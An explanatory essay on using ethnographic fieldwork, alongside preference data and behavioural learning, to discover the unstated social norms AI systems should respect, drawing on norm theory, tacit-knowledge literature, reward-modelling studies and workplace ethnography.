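# Ethnographic fieldwork as a way to find the unstated norms AI systems should respect

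## Tacit norms and how ethnographers study them

Ethnographers spend long periods with a group in its own setting and write an account of what the members do and what it means to them. Anthropologists developed this method to study societies far from their own, and sociologists and designers later used it in hospitals, offices and homes. Some AI researchers now propose using it to find expectations that people rarely put into words but that an AI system ought to respect.

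Suppose a woman is cooking for a friend who has been sleeping in her spare room. Her voice assistant reads out a message from her brother, asking whether the friend is still there and how much longer he is staying. An ordinary software test would find no error, because the assistant read the message accurately to the right person, and she had turned on reading aloud for times when her hands are busy. Yet everyone in the room knows that something has gone wrong. She never told the assistant not to read such a message in front of her friend, and it wouldn't have occurred to her to, because she has never had to tell a human visitor.

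### What makes a rule a norm

The assistant broke a norm, a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and think people ought to. This definition condenses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), which defines norms in terms of two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do (they don't read private messages aloud in company). A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do (the friend and the brother would both think it wrong). Bicchieri adds that enough people must know the rule exists and applies to the situation, and that their willingness to follow it must depend on those expectations.

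That dependence separates norms from habits and preferences. Bicchieri writes that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. Similarly, the woman in the kitchen may like her messages short, and would still like them short if everybody else preferred long ones. Values are broader than norms. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, describe values as abstract goals that hold across situations, while norms attach to particular roles and settings. Privacy and hospitality both matter in the kitchen, but neither value determines what to do with a message that the friend's taxi is outside.

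Laws differ from social norms because a state sets them out explicitly. Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a legal rule specifies whom it binds, when it applies and what the penalty is. A social norm is often unspoken and much vaguer, and people enforce it with gossip, ridicule or a cold silence. She also distinguishes moral rules from social norms, though she grants that the line is debatable. "Nobody else pays their dues" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but no one accepts that kind of excuse for murder.

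Bicchieri also expresses the idea in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting no matter what the other does. A norm of cooperation changes how they rank the outcomes, partly because defecting on someone who cooperates brings disapproval.

| Outcome for one player | Rank without the norm | Rank with the norm |
|---|---|---|
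| Both cooperate | Second | Best |
| Player defects, other cooperates | Best | Third |
| Both defect | Third | Second |
| Player cooperates, other defects | Worst | Worst |

In a prisoner's dilemma without a norm of cooperation, mutual defection is the only stable outcome. With one, mutual cooperation is stable too. The same holds for a whole group, so a norm that seems secure can disappear quickly once people stop expecting each other to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which went from ordinary to unacceptable. Because norms can change like this, any written record of one needs a date.

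It also follows that norms cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Many norms are prohibitions, and when everyone obeys a prohibition, an observer never sees the prohibited act. A year of recordings from the kitchen might contain no case of anyone reading a private message aloud to a guest, but this could also be because the family got few messages. Bicchieri gives the example of the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. By his account, they were starving and tried to avoid owing each other anything. They hunted alone and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. An observer would have seen hardly any reciprocity, yet only a norm of reciprocity explains why they mended their roofs at night.

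### Three accounts of "tacit"

A tacit norm is one that people apply and whose violation they notice, but that they do not normally state and may be unable to state. Not stating a norm and being unable to state it are very different obstacles to writing it down, and the classic writers on the subject disagree about which one matters.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opens *The Tacit Dimension* with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) traces this to how attention works. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). Polanyi argues that nobody can give the same thing both kinds of awareness at once, so a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Recognising a face works the same way. British police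 at the time built likenesses from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the composite was still only one clue among others.

Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be studied. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. But he claimed that the description is always incomplete, and that a learner closes the remaining gap by intelligent effort. By the same reasoning, a written rule for a norm can be useful and still depend heavily on what its reader knows. For example, "Do not read private messages aloud in front of guests" works well for someone who already knows whether a grandmother who stays every winter is a guest.

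A written rule can be correct without resembling what goes on in the person who follows it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on this literature, discusses Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* is the angle of imbalance. Human cyclists don't compute this. The sociologist Harry Collins observed that a fast enough robot might, and concluded that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. The essay objects that a robot's success changes nothing about what the cyclist knows. That objection seems right, but it matters little to someone writing instructions for the robot.

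Collins's main contribution is to sort tacit knowledge by why it goes unstated. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. He had met plenty of it in the 1970s among British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had got something essential through personal contact. Relational knowledge can be written down, a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what bodies do. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people hold it only by taking part in that society's life. Collins thinks nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge leads there. The publisher's summary of Collins's book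 uses cycling to illustrate the last two categories. Balancing is somatic, and getting through traffic among other people is collective.

The kitchen example has both sorts. If the host has lost her job and doesn't want her friend to know, she could tell the assistant so in one sentence. Judging which of her brother's messages would embarrass whom, and how badly, looks much more like Collins's collective knowledge. Collins warns that all the kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person who has them and usually occur together, so a fieldworker will often learn which kind something unsaid is only by trying to write it down. He was writing before large language models existed. If a model can learn collective knowledge from enough text, it can follow some norms that nobody has managed to spell out, and the case for fieldwork is weaker.

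Harold Garfinkel locates the difficulty elsewhere, in noticing that there is a norm to describe. He founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people make their everyday conduct orderly and understandable to each other. He called the expectations behind familiar scenes "seen but unnoticed", as vom Lehn (2017) recounts in *Ethnomethodology*. On this view, the norm is in plain sight, everyone present is using it, and it may be easy to put into words once noticed. In *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities*, Garfinkel (1967) complained that sociologists started from such scenes but had almost no methods for detecting what they consisted of.

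Whether anyone can write a norm down depends on why it is unstated. If people have merely failed to mention or notice it, a patient observer can put it in a sentence they will recognise as true. For a norm that rests on judgement only members have, the observer can record cases, reasons and exceptions, but a sentence summarising them will be a rough guide.

### Why ethnographers watch as well as ask

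Asking people about their norms takes far less work than living among them, so the argument for ethnography depends on evidence that what people say differs from what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites some of this evidence. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported a sharp contrast between widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States and the tolerant treatment he witnessed. In the early 1970s interviewers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Either they misjudged other landlords or some of them overstated their own willingness, and the survey alone cannot show which.

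This evidence is less damning for interviews than it looks. The encyclopedia calls the findings on belief and behaviour mixed, and notes that the studies seldom distinguished what people personally think right from what they believe others think right. The second belief is often the one that affects behaviour. A 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur found that the main influence on discriminatory conduct was what people took society to expect of them. A good interviewer can ask about these expectations directly, and "What would your neighbours say?" is a better question about norms than "What do you think?" However, this works only for norms that someone has thought to ask about.

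Being present gets around that problem, but the ethnographer then has to interpret what they see. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) argued that ethnography is defined by thick description rather than by techniques such as mapping fields or keeping a diary. A thick description gives an action together with the context and meaning that make it the action it is. Geertz took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, along with an example in which two boys contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. A third boy does it to mock the winker, and may practise at home in front of a mirror. The thin description "a boy rapidly contracts his right eyelid" fits all of these cases equally well.

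A messier case comes from Geertz's own field notes. In 1912 robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen in the highlands of Morocco. Cohen, a local sheikh and a party of armed men seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, and after long talks the two sides settled on five hundred sheep as damages. Cohen and the Berbers saw the sheep as an indemnity he was owed under a customary trade pact. The French, who had banned such pacts, refused to believe him, took him for a spy, imprisoned him and kept the sheep. Geertz heard the story in 1968, and he acknowledged that ethnographic data are the researcher's constructions of other people's constructions. Another ethnographer might therefore interpret the same account differently.

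Geertz also opposed reducing a culture to a set of written rules, which is something AI developers badly want. His colleague Ward Goodenough had defined culture as whatever a person must know or believe to act acceptably to a society's members, which made the ethnographer's task to write an "ethnographic algorithm" that would let an outsider pass for a native. Geertz thought this led to endless argument over whether such rules captured what people really think or were only clever simulations of it. That objection has less force for AI than for anthropology, because a developer can accept a clever simulation if it produces the right conduct. The wink example is a more serious problem for developers, because a rule about winking is useless to a system that cannot tell winks from twitches, and the information needed to distinguish them is in the thick description.

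Ethnographers also learn from breakdowns, when someone violates an expectation and other people's reactions reveal it. Breakdowns are informative because, in Bicchieri's theory, people mostly follow norms as default rules that a situation cues automatically, and become aware of the underlying beliefs only when something challenges them. Garfinkel had his students break expectations on purpose. People who have lived abroad have done it by accident, since nobody tells newcomers how long they can look at a stranger. A reaction shows that something was wrong, but not what. The woman's wince might be about the guest, the volume, her brother's tone or the burning dinner, and one incident is not enough to tell which. An ethnographer waits for the next message, and watches what happens when her sister is in the room instead.

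### Where a norm can enter an AI system

A norm identified through fieldwork can go in four places. One is the model specification, a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave (some developers call theirs a constitution). *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) found that developers largely wrote such rules by working with domain and legal experts, adapting texts such as the UN's declaration on human rights, consulting the public, or sometimes relying on a designer's instinct.

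Norms can also enter an AI system through its training data. This data can include worked examples of a norm, and it usually includes preference data, which records which of two or more outputs people chose or rated higher. A norm can enter this way without anyone stating it, which is attractive for tacit norms but also means that nobody may know whether it did. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on aligning language models with social expectations, and the most common label for what the papers were trying to align was "underspecified". In the work built on preference data, values, morals and norms mostly entered indirectly, through the ratings.

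A norm can also be used as a test. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, doubt that a score of 90% on culture questions shows much grasp of a culture, and want evaluation to include ethnographic study of real interactions. They also argue that cultural fit exists only in a particular exchange, because it depends on the cues a user supplies. That points to the last place, the information a system receives during use. No specification or training set can contain the fact that a friend is sitting in this kitchen tonight. The assistant has to get that from a sensor, a calendar or the woman herself, and she is unlikely to mention it unless she already knows it matters.

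## What preference data captures and what it misses

Preference data already lets developers pick up norms that nobody has written down. If it works well enough, they don't need months of ethnographic fieldwork to find them. Whether it does depends on how much of a norm a choice between two outputs can capture.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Suppose the woman in the kitchen asks her assistant what to do with leftover rice. The developer samples two replies from the model. Both suggest a dish, and one also adds a reminder that her prescription is ready to collect. A rater picks one of the two replies. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices over many prompts.

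Next the developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score. The scores have to account for the choices, and the standard link between them is the Bradley–Terry formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

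where r is the score. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and only the gap between the scores matters. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices that raters actually made. With plenty of data on one pair of replies, the fitted gap comes out at ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who picked A.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the choices using the same formula.)

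The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything else that affected the rater's choice. It might be the rater's income, the month, or the instructions they had. For norms, the most important hidden context is often the setting.

### One reminder, two settings

In an invented example, the user is alone in 60% of settings, and 90% of raters in those settings prefer the reply that volunteers the reminder. In the other 40%, someone else is in the room, and only 20% of raters prefer that reply. The comparisons are split 60/40 between the two kinds of setting.

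| Setting | Share of comparisons | Raters who prefer the reminder | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 60% | 90% | +2.20 |
| Someone else present | 40% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled, setting not recorded | 100% | 62% | +0.49 |

The pooled preference for the reminder is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Without a record of the setting, the reward model can learn only one reward gap for all settings, ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Because that gap is positive, a model trained with this reward learns to volunteer the reminder everywhere, including in settings where four in five raters would rather it didn't.

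Even such a small gap generally produces a model that strongly favors giving the reminder. Under the usual penalty, training multiplies the model's original odds of giving the reminder by exp(gap / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. At a typical β of 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 134. A model that originally gave the reminder half the time would then give it more than 99% of the time.

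If the data records the setting and the model can detect it in use, the model can volunteer the reminder when the gap is +2.20 and omit it when the gap is −1.39. It would then do what the rater wanted in 86% of cases instead of 62%. Both calculations use the same raters and choices, but the second adds a column for the setting.

Pooling ratings also discards how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. They illustrate the danger with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer ones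 lose information they need to afford college. Pooling could also hide the harm done by the prescription reminder, because each rater's choice counts equally even though the reminder is a small convenience to someone alone and may be mortifying in front of a colleague.

### Norms that never reach the rater

Preference data often misses a norm because raters never had to choose between a reply that followed it and one that broke it. If neither reply discloses anything private, or both do, the rater's choice carries no information about disclosure.

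Replies sampled from current models can be very similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies to everyday prompts, with the replies curated to span known differences in values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Sets of four sampled replies, about the most that raters usually see, included one with traditional values only 15% of the time and one that stressed economic and physical security 30% of the time. The same problem applies to norms, because raters can't choose a reply they aren't shown.

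Raters also seldom get the option of silence, since a comparison of two replies assumes that the assistant should say something. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which saying nothing is often correct. In groups of two to four, 89 participants planned trips or discussed research in a typed chat. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, and each member marked when, if ever, a message should have appeared. The researchers then gave fifteen models the chats one turn at a time to see when they would post each message.

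The models posted 46.4% of their messages before the earliest moment that any participant would have accepted. When they posted live, 50.5% of their messages came at a point that at least one participant found acceptable, compared with 92.7% when they could read the whole conversation first. Wang and colleagues also classified the reasons that the models gave for speaking. In 92.8% of cases the reason was only that the message was relevant, and in 0.14% the reasoning covered whether to wait.

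This study does not show that preference training caused the interruptions, and people who had not been in the chats were also too early 39.7% of the time when they tried the live task. Participants rejected a message outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgments, unsurprisingly, since the messages were meant to be useful. The results are therefore better evidence about waiting than about staying silent for good. Still, someone reading a reply on a screen can easily judge its relevance but not the value of waiting to send it.

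Raters usually see only that screen, not the setting. Zent, Khadar and colleagues call this "context-blindness" in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (2026). They argue that surveys and crowdsourcing collect preferences cut off from the situations in which people make real decisions. A crowdworker who sees the question about rice doesn't know that a friend is sitting at the table. They will probably imagine a person alone with a device, because they are alone with one themselves.

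The rater may also be the wrong person to ask. The friend in the kitchen has more at stake in the brother's message than the user does, but he has no account and will never rate anything. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking every member of each group, so their results show how well one member's judgment represents the others' views. When one participant thought a moment was ideal, another member found it acceptable 76.1% of the time and ideal 40.6% of the time. The groups were small, fairly egalitarian, and drawn largely from American universities and social networks, so a manager and the people she manages might agree less.

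### The case for learning norms from conduct

Preference data can still capture tacit norms, because raters draw on a lifetime of social experience when they choose between replies. Someone who couldn't explain why a reply sounds curt will still choose the other one, and the reward model can learn from that choice without anyone putting the norm into words. On this view, ethnography adds an unnecessary step. It turns practice into text, losing some of it on the way, and a machine then has to turn the text back into practice. If what people choose, write and do already reflects the norms, it would be better to learn from that directly.

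Language models can predict people's judgments of everyday norms well. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 places to get 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate some of these situations from 0 to 9 for appropriateness, and asked language models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Three other models from 2025 each beat at least 96% of participants.

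The comparison was a little uneven because the models were predicting an average while the people were giving their own opinions. The models also shared some mistakes. For example, all four rated mumbling at the movies as much less acceptable than people did, probably because "mumbling" sounds rude and the models did not account for it being the considerate way to talk in a cinema. But those models are more than a year old, and models' ignorance of ordinary manners is probably a weak argument for fieldwork.

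Knowing a norm is different from noticing that it applies. A model could presumably say, if asked, that one shouldn't read out a message about a guest in front of him. The assistant read it out because nobody asked whether it should and it didn't know he was there. Strimling and colleagues had already selected the relevant facts in their situations. The phrase "crying on a bus" already specifies the behaviour and the feature of the setting to consider.

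Learning from conduct goes further than a quiz, because it uses what people do in a particular place. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, learn a community's norms from the replies it accepts, without any raters. Their method first converts each post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. For a new post, it finds the most similar past posts (150 of them in the main tests) and looks at the replies to those. A candidate reply x then gets a density score

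density(x) = (1/k) Σ K(x, xⱼ)

where the xⱼ are the k past replies and K is large when two replies are close together and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. A reply that resembles many accepted ones scores highly. The method treats the denser of two candidates as the one the community prefers, and trains a language model on these inferred preferences with DPO.

Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on seven Reddit forums where members' votes show which of two replies they preferred. Without using any votes, density identified the preferred reply between 57% and 72% of the time, depending on the forum, compared with 50% for guessing and between 65% and 80% for a reward model trained on human preferences. Density did better where the voters agreed more strongly.

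They then trained models for eating-disorder support groups and for Russian-language communities documenting a conflict, where asking outsiders to rate replies would be unreliable and ethically awkward. Language models acted as judges after being checked against human experts on 200 examples. These judges preferred the density-trained model to the untrained one in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but to a model simply trained on the community's own text in only 54% to 58%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from training on what members write.

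Density measures what is common, which corresponds to Bicchieri's empirical expectations. It doesn't show what members think one ought to do, and Gerard and Volkova warn against reading acceptance as endorsement. It also leaves out people who read without posting and people who left, though someone who left because of a hurtful reply might have the most to say about the norm. The method learns harmful norms as readily as good ones. Prohibitions are as hard to detect here as in any other record of behaviour, because a forbidden reply should fall in an empty region, but so should a helpful one that nobody has happened to write. Gerard and Volkova report that the scores become unreliable in such regions.

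The strongest evidence for learning from behaviour comes from a much simpler setting. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing point. Each player could only speed up or slow down, and lost points for doing either. The first player across won 50 points. In a collision, the vehicle lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150. The players couldn't talk, so they had to work out from each other's movements who would give way.

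The researchers compared the 3,456 recorded encounters by how well the two players did together, and extracted three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good encounters it soon becomes clear who will go first. The measure is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the predicted chances of the pedestrian going first, the vehicle going first, and a collision. It falls quickly when things go smoothly and stays high until late in encounters that end in a crash.
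- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority while the other yields. Each player gets an angle from 0° (concerned only with their own progress) to 90° (only with the other's), and in good encounters the two angles add up to about 90°.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed tends to go first, and the vehicle, which loses less in a crash, goes first somewhat more often.

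Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into a language model's prompt and trained a small network to copy its decisions quickly enough to play in real time. In tests with 24 new people, the agent and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as pairs with an agent built from a plain prompt, and 43% more than pairs of humans. The human partners also benefited. The researchers had not interviewed pedestrians or observed them at crossings.

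This result also counts against the view that conduct is enough. Yang and colleagues trained other agents to imitate the human players directly, and in simulated games none of them matched the agent with the principles. This is partly to be expected, since an agent that imitates average players will tend to play at about their level. But the agent that learned only from the smoothest encounters did worse than those that had also seen clumsier ones. Yang and colleagues think it never learned how to recover when coordination starts to fail, and ethnographers value breakdowns for a similar reason.

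These principles also may not be norms. They describe what successful players do, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone thought the other player ought to have yielded. The game's designers had already decided that only position, speed and the payoffs could matter, so researchers can search a record that holds everything relevant. In the kitchen, no one knows in advance which of the many details to log.

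### Recording the reasons and the person

Preference data can include the rater's reason as well as their choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the reason matters. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't speak that language and asks for English. In the other, it says which two words it can't understand and asks what they mean. The rater preferred the second reply and wrote that the first seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that reason, an analyst might conclude that people like detail, because the second reply is longer. The choice alone is compatible with both explanations, but only the rater's involves a norm about how to treat people.

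Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, turns the reasons raters give for their choices into written principles. A language model rewrites each reason as a general rule, software groups similar rules, and the language model summarises each group. The method builds a short constitution from the summaries that best predict raters' choices, along with principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave. Bell and colleagues compared this constitution with one inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people, 41 preferred the grounded version for their own use and 10 preferred the other. When 50 different people rated the principles one at a time, the two sets received nearly the same ratings.

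The comparison doesn't isolate the value of reasons, because the winning constitution had both the reasons and the general statements behind it. The statements may have contributed more to the result than the reasons did. All the participants' answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution, and those topics are much more common in the statements than in the reasons. Fairness, for instance, appears in 11.5% of the statements and 0.7% of the reasons. Bell and colleagues' explanation is that principles a model already follows rarely come up when people rate its replies.

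People can also give only the reasons they can put into words, though discussing outputs in a group may draw out more. The summarising step then loses some of what they did say, because its prompt tells the model to leave out contextual details. That makes sense for a general constitution, but context is often the most important part of a norm. For example, one of the ten final principles is "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner," which the assistant could have followed perfectly while reading out the brother's message.

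The general statements came from the PRISM dataset. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Most of them also held live conversations, 8,011 in total, with 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so researchers can study disagreements that most datasets average away. The scale also records how strongly someone prefers a reply, which a choice between two replies does not.

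With these links, Kirk and colleagues could ask what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew samples of Americans, let each sample pick its favourite model, and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. When the sample came only from men, or only from white people, those outside the group tended to do worse than under a representative sample. The most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time that they saw it alongside others. What people called important in the survey also correlated only weakly with what they said had mattered in an actual conversation. The researchers suggest the task's design may explain some of this, but the weak correlation is a reason to be careful about replacing observation with a questionnaire.

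PRISM doesn't fix the other omissions. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn traditional or security-minded preferences from its data because the replies were too similar, even though the raters were varied. PRISM also records who each rater is, but not who else is present. Knowing the rater helps with the reminder example if some people are always alone and others always have company. But most people are alone on some days and have company on others. Even a complete profile of the woman in the kitchen would only give an average over her week, so the assistant would still be wrong either when she is alone or when she has a friend over.

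### What more data could fix

Several of these gaps look fixable without fieldwork. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four replies representing "diverse values", and coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of security-minded ones from 30% to 53%. Training on such sets also made those preferences learnable. *ProACT* (2026), a framework for agents in group conversations, lets the agent explicitly choose silence instead of a message at every turn, so raters could compare the two. Wang and colleagues got judgments from everyone in a conversation for $35 per person, though only from people who had agreed to take part. Bystanders are harder to reach, but a developer who knows that they matter can try to recruit them.

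The setting is a harder case. It would be easy to add a column to the reminder data for whether other people were present, and a few thousand more comparisons would then probably measure the norm better than a fieldworker could. But someone first has to suspect that company matters, rather than the hour, the volume or the kind of medicine, and the existing data can't settle this if it recorded none of them. Wang and colleagues make a related point about transcripts, which show what people said but not when they would have welcomed something that nobody said. Being in the room helps most here, because an observer can see the friend look down at his plate.

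Statistics can at least suggest where to look. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something outside the data is influencing people's choices. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the mixture without any label for it. On the reminder data, it ought to show that raters disagree for some unrecorded reason, and a developer could send someone to find out why. However, the method depends on disagreement. If every rater sat alone at a desk and pictured a user who was also alone, 90% of them would choose the reminder, and the data would contain no sign that anyone had ever minded it.

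## Participant observation in workplaces

A developer who suspects that something outside the data is affecting people's choices can send a researcher to find out in the workplace where those people will use the system. In participant observation, the researcher does some of the work while recording it. Over weeks or months, she learns what the people there expect of each other, partly by watching and partly by making mistakes.

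### Learning a job in order to study it

A company building an assistant to pass messages to nurses might first pay an ethnographer to spend two months on a hospital ward.

She first needs permission from the hospital's managers, who can also influence which shifts she sees and whom she meets. This is a serious objection to workplace fieldwork, because the people who grant access often have the most to gain from a flattering account. Ethnographers get around it partly by finding people themselves. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, studied three American factories that had bought Baxter, a two-armed robot designed to work beside people without a cage. Their contacts at each company suggested some of the interviewees, but they also approached workers they had seen on the factory floor and people whose names came up in other interviews.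 Even so, they interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and only three operators, the group that worked alongside the robot.

Next she chooses a role. Sauppé and Mutlu watched without joining in. The ethnographer on the ward can't work as a nurse, so she volunteers to help the clerk, answering the phone and carrying messages. This leaves her less time to write notes, but it puts her in roughly the position the software will have. The role also gives her a rank, and nurses will correct a clerk for things they might let pass in a senior doctor.

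The fieldworker spends the first few days learning the job. She needs some competence before she can notice much, because someone who can't tell a routine drug round from an emergency won't know which of the nurses' silences are meaningful. When she makes a mistake on the fourth day, she writes it up in her field notes that evening, recording what happened separately from what she thinks it meant.

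| What happened | What it might mean |
|---|---|
| The ethnographer tells nurse A, who is counting tablets at the medicine trolley, that a patient's daughter is on the phone. Nurse A keeps counting and doesn't look up. | She didn't hear, or she is annoyed. |
| Nurse B takes the ethnographer by the elbow, leads her away and says, "Not at the trolley." | There is a rule about the trolley, or about nurse A. |
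| Nurse B takes the call and asks the daughter to ring back at eleven. | This call could wait. Perhaps an urgent one couldn't. |

The two columns matter because her first interpretation may be wrong. If she had written only "nurse A was rude to me", she would have no record of the event to reinterpret when she learned more.

The ethnographer probably wouldn't have found this rule through interviews. If she had asked the nurses when a clerk shouldn't interrupt them, they would probably have said "when we're busy", which is too general to help because they are always busy. A question about the trolley would have worked, but only someone who already knew that the trolley mattered would think to ask it. She would probably have missed the rule by watching alone too, because there is nothing to see when everyone obeys a prohibition. Nurse B's stepping in on nurse A's behalf is also some evidence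 that people on the ward think a clerk *ought* not to interrupt then.

The fieldworker now has something specific to ask about. She will learn more by asking nurse B about the last time someone interrupted a drug count than by proposing a rule and seeing if the nurse agrees, because people often agree out of politeness. Nurse B might say that a miscount can hurt a patient, that anyone may interrupt if a patient collapses, and that doctors are supposed to wait but don't.

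The ethnographer then goes back to check whether the pattern holds on the night shift, among temporary staff and at the other trolley, looking especially for cases that don't fit. If only nurse B ever objects, she has found one nurse's preference. If nurse A discusses the weather while counting, the rule may cover only phone calls.

The nurses probably behave differently because the fieldworker is taking notes, so her notes are a poor guide to how often nurses interrupt each other. They are a better guide to norms, because people on their best behaviour act on what they think others expect of them. The nurses are more likely to hide the shortcuts that everyone on the ward accepts but nobody wants a manager to see. A long stay helps reveal these shortcuts, since it's hard to stay on one's best behaviour for two months while looking after sick people.

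### Photocopiers and expert systems

Fieldwork became a way of designing computer systems largely through studies of photocopiers at Xerox. The company's copiers had gained many functions, but customers could use only three or four of them, the same ones competitors' machines had. Duguid (2013) recalls in *On rereading* that more detailed instructions threatened to overwhelm people, and that someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox instead put an "expert help system" into the copier, meant to infer what users were trying to do and guide them through it.

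The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied videotapes of people using this copier for the first time. According to the University of Cologne's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a summary of her thesis, the copier guessed the user's plan from whichever actions it could detect, then interpreted later actions as steps in that plan. But it could detect very little. If two people stood at the machine arguing about what an instruction meant, it would register only that someone had pressed a button. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman said the system could not follow people "just by assuming that they were carrying out a plan".

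Suchman's (1985) thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions*, contrasts two views of action. On one view, a plan comes first and prescribes what a person does, at whatever level of detail. On the other, which she took from then-recent social science, plans derive from situated action, meaning action that people work out in particular circumstances. She didn't deny that people make plans or that plans are useful, but she argued that a person refers to a plan along the way and still has to apply it to whatever is in front of them. Written norms have to be applied in the same way. A newcomer who reads "Don't interrupt at the trolley" still has to decide whether a nurse who has stopped counting to look for a pen is "at the trolley".

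Suchman recorded people struggling with a machine, while Julian Orr's research came closer to taking part in people's working lives. According to Books in Progress, Xerox hired him in 1979 to provide technical support for two machines in development at Palo Alto, and by 1984 he was studying the technicians who repaired customers' copiers. Xerox wanted these technicians to look like office workers, so they carried their tools in briefcases.

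The official description of photocopier technicians' work left out much of what made them good at it. In *Talking About Machines* (1996), Orr describes repair as continuous improvisation involving a technician, a customer and a machine. Technicians diagnosed the most baffling faults by talking, building up a coherent story of what had gone wrong. They then told each other these "war stories", so that a technician who had never met the fault would know about it. Someone designing a support tool from the job description would have missed this storytelling, and a manager might easily have mistaken it for time-wasting. Orr's account shows that technicians shared what they had learned, but not that they thought they ought to. To establish that norm, one would want to see how they treated a colleague who kept what he had learned to himself.

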